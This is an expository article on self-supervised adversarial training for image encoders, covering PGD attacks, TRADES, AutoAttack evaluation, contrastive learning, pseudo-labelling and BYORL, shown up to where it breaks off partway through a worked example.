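# Self-supervised adversarial training and the robust generalisation gap

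## Adversarial training, self-supervised learning and how robustness is measured

Self-supervised adversarial training is a family of methods for making an image encoder robust without class labels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that a classifier can use to predict what the image shows. An encoder is robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the image have little effect on its features.

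Self-supervised adversarial training combines two older methods. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by attacking it during training and correcting it with the true labels. Self-supervised learning extracts useful features from unlabelled images but doesn't protect against attacks. Researchers combine the two partly because robust training needs more data than ordinary training, and labelled images are much harder to obtain than unlabelled ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. Two problems have persisted. The encoders are much more robust on their training images than on new ones, and they lose accuracy on unaltered images.

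### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Take a classifier $g$ that outputs one score per class, an image $x$ that $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$, and a limit $\varepsilon$. A second valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if

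$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z)\le\varepsilon .$$

The set of all permitted $z$ is the threat model. The most common distance $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes) and at 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Computers usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once. In this benchmark, the attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights.

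These limits are small enough that the true label should not change. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) offers some evidence for this on CIFAR-10, citing an earlier measurement in which training images of different classes lay more than 16/255 apart. Boxes of radius 8/255 around images of different classes therefore do not overlap, so the training set does not rule out a perfectly robust classifier. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting this kind of perturbation is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness. A real-world attacker could, for example, rotate the image or put a sticker on the object.

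Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%, with a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 and on an easier task.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard tool for finding adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. It needs a loss $L$ to push upwards, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y$ for the true label, one step is

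$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

Written out as a procedure:

1. Start from a random point in the permitted box around the original image.
2. Run the network on it and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value this gives the direction in which the loss rises.
4. Keep only the sign and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
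5. Clip any value that has left the box back to the box's edge. This is the projection $\Pi$.
6. Go back to step 2, a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of two levels each and a limit of eight levels. A pixel can move from its original value to the limit in four steps, which leaves three for changing direction. The fast gradient sign method instead takes a single full-size step. It takes little compute, but at large $\varepsilon$, networks trained against it alone overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

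Mądry and colleagues tested how strong an attack PGD is by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images, and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Adversarial training with labels

Supervised adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

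$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that each weight update uses attacked images instead of the originals. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the exact worst case is a descent direction for the whole problem, which justifies this procedure. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and PGD does not find exact worst cases, but the loss still fell in the experiments.

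Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each update needs several extra passes through the network, and robust classification requires a larger network. Small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, the large adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training.

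Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, took the exchange between the two numbers as their starting point. They split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so that a permitted perturbation can carry them across. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

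$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\;+\;\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term encourages smoothness by penalising any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on the worst nearby image, whether or not either is correct. An attack that works by increasing the difference between two outputs makes no progress if it starts at $x'=x$, because the outputs are equal there and the gradient is zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise before the first step.

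The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much clean accuracy is traded for robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased PGD robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The same paper gives a toy example in which some trade-off is unavoidable. Labels alternate along a line in stretches of width $\varepsilon$. The best classifier for clean points makes no errors on them but fails on every point under attack, while a classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time in both settings. CIFAR-10 classes are not interleaved that tightly, at least in the training set, yet the trade-off also appears there, so the toy example cannot be the whole explanation.

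The smoothness term does not contain the label $y$, so unlabelled images could help to estimate it, as Zhang and colleagues noted. The first term still needs labels, and training without any labels requires another way to make the features meaningful.

### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised learning supplies that source by making up a task from the images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimCLR, in which the task is to recognise two distorted copies of one image, called views, as belonging together. The distortions are random cropping, colour changes and blur. The encoder turns a view into a feature vector $h$, and a small network on top of it, the projector, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. The loss is computed on $z$. After training, the projector is discarded and the encoder is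 kept.

A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. For view $i$ and its partner $j$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, −1 for opposite ones) and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. This is the usual form of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. It is easiest to read as a multiple-choice question: given view $i$, pick its partner out of the $2N-1$ other views. The loss is low when the two views of one image lie close together and the views of other images, the negatives, lie far off. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for every pair. Papers differ over the denominator. SimCLR keeps the partner in it, whereas Luo and colleagues write it with negatives only.

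What the features represent depends on the choice of distortions. With cropping alone, two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and a network can match them by colour histogram without learning anything about the object. Training therefore distorts the colours too. Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR but slightly hurt supervised training, an early sign that the two approaches may be hard to combine.

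Other methods drop the negatives. The danger is then collapse: if the loss only rewards agreement between two views, an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image gets a perfect score. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, avoid this in their method SimSiam with an asymmetry. Both views go through the same encoder and projector, giving $z_1$ and $z_2$. A further small network, the predictor, turns $z_1$ into $p_1$ and $z_2$ into $p_2$, and the loss is

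$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\big)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\big).$$

The stop-gradient treats its argument as a constant, so each term moves only the prediction towards the target. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum of −1 and ImageNet accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Removing the predictor had the same effect. The reason the asymmetry works is less clear, but Chen and He hypothesise that training in effect alternates between two sets of unknowns.

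BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent") came slightly earlier and also has a predictor and no negatives. Its targets come from a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow moving average of the first copy's. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target, both scaled to length one. This equals two minus twice their cosine similarity, so in that respect BYOL and SimSiam minimise the same thing. Chen and He describe SimSiam as BYOL without the momentum encoder.

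### Testing an encoder that has no classes

None of these encoders can name what is in a picture, so nobody can read a robust accuracy off them directly. The tester has to attach a classifier first, and that takes labels. With $f$ for the encoder, $c$ for a classifier on top of it (a single linear layer, in the first two cases necessarily) and $\ell$ for cross-entropy, there are three common ways:

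$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear probing:}\quad & \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(c(f(x)),y\big)\\
\text{adversarial linear probing:}\quad & \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(c(f(x+\delta)),y\big)\\
\text{adversarial full fine-tuning:}\quad & \min_{c,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(c(f(x+\delta)),y\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In linear probing, the encoder stays frozen and the linear layer trains only on clean images, so any robustness must come mostly from the features. This makes it the most informative test of the pretraining, and several papers treat it as the main one, under the name standard linear finetuning. Adversarial linear probing also freezes the encoder but trains the layer on attacked images, so the layer can put more weight on features that change little under attack. Adversarial full fine-tuning trains all the weights, using the encoder only as a starting point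 for supervised adversarial training. A good score may therefore be due more to the fine-tuning than to the pretraining, and the fair comparison is with the same supervised training from random weights.

Whichever method the tester chooses, the final attack goes through the encoder and classifier together and is designed to cause a misclassification. The attack used during label-free pretraining has a different aim because there are no classes.

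Labels enter only at this stage. Some papers instead use the name "self-supervised adversarial training" for pseudo-labelling that starts from a labelled set. In that method, an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images, its outputs then serve as labels for a larger unlabelled collection, and a robust classifier trains on both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the loss for a TRADES version of this scheme. Here the name refers only to training whose signal comes from the images themselves.

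### PGD, AutoAttack and what a robust accuracy is worth

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. The usual quick check, 20-step PGD, can be weak in ways that are easy to miss.

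Croce and Hein traced the failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size. The other is cross-entropy itself. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Their repair is a loss that such rescaling leaves alone:

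$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where the $z_i$ are now the class scores, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third highest. On one published defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, an improved PGD using cross-entropy left 79.7% of the images correctly classified, and the same attack with a version of the new loss left 41.2%.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size, each using a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and the user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and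 more than ten points lower for 13. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0% and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%, but one other defence fell from 68.7% to 36.5%.

PGD and AutoAttack measure robust accuracy differently, so one paper's PGD number cannot be usefully compared with another's AutoAttack number. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Its developers call it a minimal test, and RobustBench adds attacks tailored to the model where the standard ones look unreliable. The 2020 figures are also long out of date as a guide to what supervised training can achieve. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack, though with a far larger network.

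### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"Gap" can refer to at least three differences in this literature, which hypothetical accuracies can help distinguish. Suppose all the models share one architecture, the encoders were tested by linear probing, and the attack is always AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training method (invented figures, %) | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
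|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised adversarial | 58 | 40 | 80 |
| Supervised adversarial | 68 | 48 | 83 |
| Ordinary self-supervised | 0 | 0 | 92 |

The robust generalisation gap, or train-test robust gap, is a model's robust accuracy on the training images minus its robust accuracy on the test images, here 58 − 40 = 18 points. The shortfall against supervised adversarial training is the supervised model's robust accuracy on the test images minus the self-supervised model's, 48 − 40 = 8 points. The loss of clean accuracy is the accuracy on unattacked images of an encoder trained without attacks minus that of the robust encoder, 92 − 80 = 12 points.

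The three can move independently. In the table, the supervised model has the larger generalisation gap, 20 points, but is still the more robust of the two on new images. If a new regulariser cut the encoder's robust accuracy on training images from 58% to 45% and left its robust accuracy on test images at 40%, the gap would shrink from 18 points to 5. The encoder would be no more robust on new images, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if robust test accuracy rises.

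The papers' use of "gap" can be confusing. In Luo and colleagues' paper, the robustness gap of more than eight points on CIFAR-10 is how far self-supervised training falls short of supervised training. Their "training-test distribution gap" is a statistical distance between distorted training images and undistorted test images, and does not measure accuracy.

The measured drop in clean accuracy depends on which model is used as the reference. Bunzel computed the drop for 186 robust models from the RobustBench catalogue. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it averaged 12.0 points against the best ordinary model on record and 7.6 points against an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, the two figures were 17.9 and 8.5. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For a self-supervised encoder, the closest match is the same network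 trained with the same self-supervised loss and no attacks, as in the last row of the table. A comparison with an ordinary supervised classifier would also include any accuracy the encoder loses by learning without labels.

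## How far unlabelled data can replace labels

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images almost perfectly and still often fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that, under PGD attack, correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it had learned the classes well enough, but its robustness did not carry over. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 images, plenty for ordinary training, are too few for robust training. If they are right, more images should help, and the cost depends on whether the extra images need labels.

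### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues made the suspicion precise with an artificial problem, simple enough to solve on paper. Each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers. Its class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the image is a fixed template $\mu$, or the negative of that template, plus noise:

$$x = y\mu+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The learner doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it. The natural way is to multiply each training image by its label, so that all the templates point the same way, and take the average:

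$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i,\qquad \text{prediction}=\mathrm{sign}(\hat w\cdot x).$$

An attacker who may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

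Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), scale the model so that the cost of robustness is easy to read off. They set $\|\mu\|^2=d$ and $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d\,n_0}$ and keep $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. Then $n_0$ labelled images are enough for a classifier that makes at most one error in three on clean images. Leaving out constants and logarithms, robustness takes about

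$$n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

images. Suppose $d$ is 1,000,000, $n_0$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is just under 0.5. The formula gives 10 × 0.25 × 316, or about 790 images, against 10 for clean accuracy.

The difference comes from noise in the weights. Let every entry of $\mu$ be +1 or −1. The noise $\sigma$ is then about 56, so each number in an image carries a signal of size 1 under noise 56 times as large. Averaging ten images brings the noise in each weight down to about 18. On clean images this does little harm, because a million random errors mostly cancel out. The correct class gets a score of about 1 million, with a random spread of the same size, and the classifier is right 84% of the time. Under attack nothing cancels. The attacker knows the sign of every weight, including the weights that are almost pure noise, and can lower the score by about 7 million. More images shrink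 the noise and leave the attacker less to work with:

| Labelled images | Noise in each weight (signal = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 84% | 0% |
| 790 | 2.0 | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| 3,162 | 1.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These figures hold for the averaging classifier, and a better method might need fewer images, so Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of images any method needs. After $n$ images, the learner's best description of the two classes is a pair of identical clouds, one centred at some point $\bar z$ and the other at $-\bar z$. With few images, the entries of $\bar z$ are smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can then shift both clouds to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart because they coincide.

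The proven bound is much looser than the figures in the table. With the constants that Carmon and colleagues state, it rules out robust learning in this example only with about 7 images or fewer, which is below the 10 needed for clean accuracy. The bound passes 10 once $d$ exceeds roughly 2.2 million, and its gap above 10 widens as $d$ grows.

### Unlabelled images in the same model

Carmon and colleagues then considered the case where only $n_0$ images have labels. Their learner builds the averaging classifier from those images, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and averages again using the guesses as labels. They proved that this reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% with $288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled images, so all the extra images needed for robustness can be unlabelled.

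Wrong guesses do little damage because they mostly shorten the estimated template without changing its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. The constant in the theorem for unlabelled data is probably larger than necessary. In the example, the theorem requires 228,000 unlabelled images, while the matching theorem for labelled data requires 3,162. But a first classifier that is right 84% of the time shortens the template to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of its length, and about twice as many images would make up for that.

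Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar theorem at the same time. Their version requires only one label and a number of unlabelled images that grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

The model is highly simplified. Each class is one template plus noise, so there are no features to discover, and by construction the first few labels already give a usable classifier. All the unlabelled images also belong to one of the two classes. Carmon and colleagues relaxed this last assumption and found that if only half of the unlabelled images are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many unlabelled images in total.

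Even the number of extra images needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every pixel is +1 or −1, and a single image is again enough for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers still need many more images to become robust. But rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack that changes each pixel by less than 1, so one image is then enough for robustness too. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that a network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference.

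### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the two-stage average into a procedure for neural networks, robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attacks.
2. Use it to assign a class to every unlabelled image. These guesses are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

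With $L_{\text{rob}}$ for the adversarial loss (they used a version of TRADES), the third step minimises

$$\sum_{i}L_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{j}L_{\text{rob}}(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j),$$

where $\tilde x_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ are the unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels, and $w$ sets how much they count. The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it only ever sees clean images.

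"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Robust accuracy at 8/255, under the strongest of several attacks, was 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The attacks predate AutoAttack, so 62.5% is probably somewhat too high. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data can't replace adversarial training.

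A second experiment measured how much robust accuracy is lost when the additional images have no labels. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. At 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images rather than their true labels.

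The CIFAR-10 result also relied on labels to select the unlabelled images. Most of the 80 million images show nothing that belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and kept the 50,000 best matches per class. They used the same selection in their experiment with fewer labels, in which training with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 extra images beat supervised training with all 50,000 labels. A team with only 8,000 labels would have had to choose its extra images with a weaker classifier.

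### The concurrent experiments of Uesato and colleagues

Uesato and colleagues call their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), although it also starts from labels. Its two ingredients are pseudo-labelling, much as in robust self-training, and a smoothness loss on the unlabelled images, similar to the label-free second term of TRADES. The variant that uses both, UAT++, worked best.

"Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?" trained UAT++ on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones. The model reached 54.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% from training on the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% from training with true labels for all 36,000. UAT++ therefore recovered about 94% of the gain from labelling the extra images, though the paper reports more than 95%.

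Inaccurate pseudo-labels did little harm. Uesato and colleagues deliberately weakened the first classifier until 48% of its labels were wrong, and pseudo-labelling still beat the best purely supervised training by 6.3 points. In ordinary training, accuracy fell almost one for one with such errors. They argue that the network mainly learns from the extra images to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image, and that it can learn this even from a wrongly labelled image.

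Uesato and colleagues got weaker results with Tiny Images than Carmon and colleagues did. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, 200,000 extra images and the same network as TRADES, UAT++ beat TRADES by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.8 under a stronger one (53.4% against 52.6%). A network three times as deep reached 56.3%, but Uesato and colleagues did not report how it performs without the extra images. Using 500,000 extra images instead of 200,000 cut robust accuracy under the stronger attack to 49.0%, which they attribute to irrelevant images. They had kept only pictures from web searches for the class names and ranked them by the confidence of a classifier that had no "none of these" option.

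### Where pseudo-labels fail

In the noise experiment, 4,000 images kept their true labels during adversarial training, which gave some protection against poor pseudo-labels. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020), ran UAT++ without that protection, using only 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500 images). Its accuracy fell to 30.46% under PGD and 41.88% on clean images, and only 37.67% of its pseudo-labels were correct. A classifier trained from random weights on 500 images is too inaccurate to provide pseudo-labels for training another.

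Jiang and colleagues solved this by first training an encoder with adversarial contrastive learning (ACL). ACL uses all the images without their labels, perturbing them to increase a SimCLR loss that the encoder is trained to reduce. The trained encoder then initialises both the ordinary classifier that produces the pseudo-labels and the final robust classifier. With the same 500 labels, 86.73% of the pseudo-labels were now correct.

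The table compares their results with those of Luo and colleagues, who followed the same procedure with a later encoder, DynACL++. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and robust accuracy is measured against PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Starting point for pseudo-labelling | 1% of labels: robust | 1%: clean | 10% of labels: robust | 10%: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (UAT++) | 30.46 | 41.88 | 50.43 | 70.79 |
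| ACL encoder | 50.67 | 75.66 | 51.09 | 76.66 |
| DynACL++ encoder | 51.30 | 76.77 | 53.00 | 78.34 |

With 10% of the labels, UAT++ nearly catches up in robust accuracy but stays well behind on clean images. With 1%, it is more than 20 points behind. With an ACL encoder, ten times as many labels add only about half a point of robust accuracy.

The table compares pseudo-labelling with and without an encoder, rather than two rival methods. The UAT++ row calls for some caution because Jiang and colleagues ran that baseline themselves while proposing a method to replace it, though they report tuning every method by grid search. Luo and colleagues copied the numbers because no training code was public. There are no AutoAttack results for UAT++ here. DynACL++'s accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.95% with 1% of the labels and 48.56% with 10%, more than four points below its accuracy under PGD.

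The collapse does not contradict the Gaussian theorems, which assume that the few labels are enough to train a decent classifier. On photographs, 500 labels are enough only if the network already has useful features. The network can also learn these features from unlabelled images, but not through pseudo-labelling alone.

### A robust encoder and 500 labels

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, dropped pseudo-labels altogether. Their method, BYORL, adds an attack to BYOL. Let $v$ and $v'$ be two views of an image, $p_\theta$ the prediction of the network in training, and $z'$ the momentum encoder's output for the unattacked view $v'$. BYORL solves

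$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \Big[2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p_\theta(v+\delta),\,z'\big)\Big].$$

The attack changes the first view so that its prediction points as far as possible from the target, and the weight update moves the prediction back towards the target. Gowal and colleagues also considered running the clean view through the same network and rewarding agreement between the clean and attacked predictions. This made collapse more likely, because no attack can change the output of a collapsed encoder.

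After training, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to the labelled images. Their attack combined most of AutoAttack with another strong method. The exact figures are for a different threat model, which limits the $\ell_2$ distance (the straight-line distance between two images) to 128/255, so they can't be compared with the 8/255 results above.

BYORL reached 65.43% robust accuracy using only CIFAR-10 images and 500 labels. The best earlier method without extra data had reached 69.24% using all 50,000 labels. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 Tiny Images and doubled the width of the network, BYORL reached 75.50% with 500 labels and 77.61% with all 50,000, compared with 72.91% for the best earlier result. But Carmon and colleagues had selected those extra images using a classifier trained on labels, so the 75.50% result, unlike the 65.43% one, depended on more than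 500 labels.

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labelling when labels were scarce and a few points less accurate when they were plentiful. Across all experiments, BYORL with 500 labels did at least as well as pseudo-labelling with 5,000 to 10,000. The pseudo-labelling method was the plain version of UAT, not UAT++, but it used the same network designs as BYORL. These separate experiments support the finding of Jiang and colleagues.

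The robustness came from the encoder. With all the labels and the extra images, a linear classifier trained only on clean images scored 77.09% under the $\ell_2$ attack, and one trained on attacked images scored 77.61%. An adversarially trained linear classifier on top of an ordinary BYOL encoder scored 0.05%, so adversarial training of the last layer could not make up for features that an attacker can easily change.

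Gowal and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 encoders on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with a linear classifier trained on all the labels, BYORL features gave 14.82% robust accuracy, compared with 7.21% for features from supervised adversarial training. On STL-10, whose classes are mostly the same as CIFAR-10's, both gave about 37%. The label-free features thus helped most where the classes were new, although 14.82% is still far below what training directly on CIFAR-100 achieves.

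### Generated images and the cost of more data

Generative models have since provided a larger supply of extra images than the web. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce as many new CIFAR-like pictures as computing time allows, and they don't need the filtering that Tiny Images did. *Improving the Efficiency of Self-Supervised Adversarial Training through Latent Clustering-Based Selection* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes a separate project in which Gowal and others compared several kinds of generator. A large network trained with 100 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists scores about ten points higher.

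One hundred million images are 2,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. They take up a lot of memory, and Ghosh and colleagues add that training with extra data usually takes two to four times as many passes as ordinary adversarial training. They propose to keep only the images that matter most, on the assumption that these lie near the boundary between two classes. (They call pseudo-label training "self-supervised", in the wider sense of the term.) Their most effective selection method works as follows:

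1. Turn every unlabelled image into a feature vector and group the vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres.
2. For each image, measure the distances to the two nearest centres and take the difference. A small difference means that the image lies between two clusters, where the classifier is likely to be unsure.
3. Keep the images with the smallest differences, and mix in a share of the others so that the network doesn't overfit to borderline cases.
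4. Run robust self-training on the labelled images and this smaller set.

Ghosh and colleagues report almost the same robust accuracy when training on a selected subset with 5 to 10 times fewer extra images, whether the images came from the web or from a generator. This reduces memory use and training time, but someone still has to collect or generate the full pool before selecting from it. The method also needs a labelled set to produce the pseudo-labels.

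## Attacking the contrastive loss in a single stage

One-stage methods need no labels, unlike pseudo-labelling, which needs some true labels to start. They attack a loss computed from the images alone, so that a single encoder learns its features and its robustness at the same time. BYORL, for example, attacks the BYOL loss. The earliest one-stage methods used puzzles generated by a program, so their answers were already known.

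### Rotation, jigsaw and Selfie

Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), tried three self-supervised tasks. In the rotation task, the program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. In the jigsaw task, the program cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network predicts the permutation. In Selfie, the program masks some patches and the network selects the one that belongs in a given gap. All three are classification problems with labels that need no human annotation, so ordinary PGD works on them. In the rotation task, for example, the attack alters a rotated photograph until the network misjudges the angle, and the weight update trains the network to predict the correct angle for the altered photograph.

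The resulting encoders were useful starting points for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A 50-layer ResNet trained from random weights reached 47.22% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Starting from adversarially pretrained weights, it reached 49.61% to 51.05% in about half as many passes through the data. But pretraining on the same puzzles without attacks gave 50.42% to 50.95%, so the attacks during pretraining added almost nothing to the final robustness.

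The features were also not very robust by themselves. When Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained the remaining ones on clean images, robust accuracy was 18.22% for rotation, 6.30% for Selfie and 2.68% for jigsaw. A likely reason is that a network can solve these puzzles without learning much about the objects in an image. For example, it can often find the angle of a photograph from where the sky is, and learning to do that robustly does not give it robust features for recognising a horse.

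### An attack without a label

The contrastive loss asks for more, because the encoder has to tell each image in a batch from all the others. It also offers an attacker a natural target. The encoder should give two views of one image similar vectors, so the attack perturbs one view until its vector moves away from the other's. With $v$ and $v'$ for the two views and $N$ for the negatives, the attack looks for

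$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L_{\text{con}}\big(v+\delta,\ v',\ N\big).$$

PGD solves this approximately, as in supervised training, but follows the gradient of a different loss.

A small example shows what the attack does to the loss. Let the temperature be 0.5, and let the view have just two negatives, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it. Its similarity to its partner is 0.9. In the form of InfoNCE that keeps the partner in the denominator, the loss is

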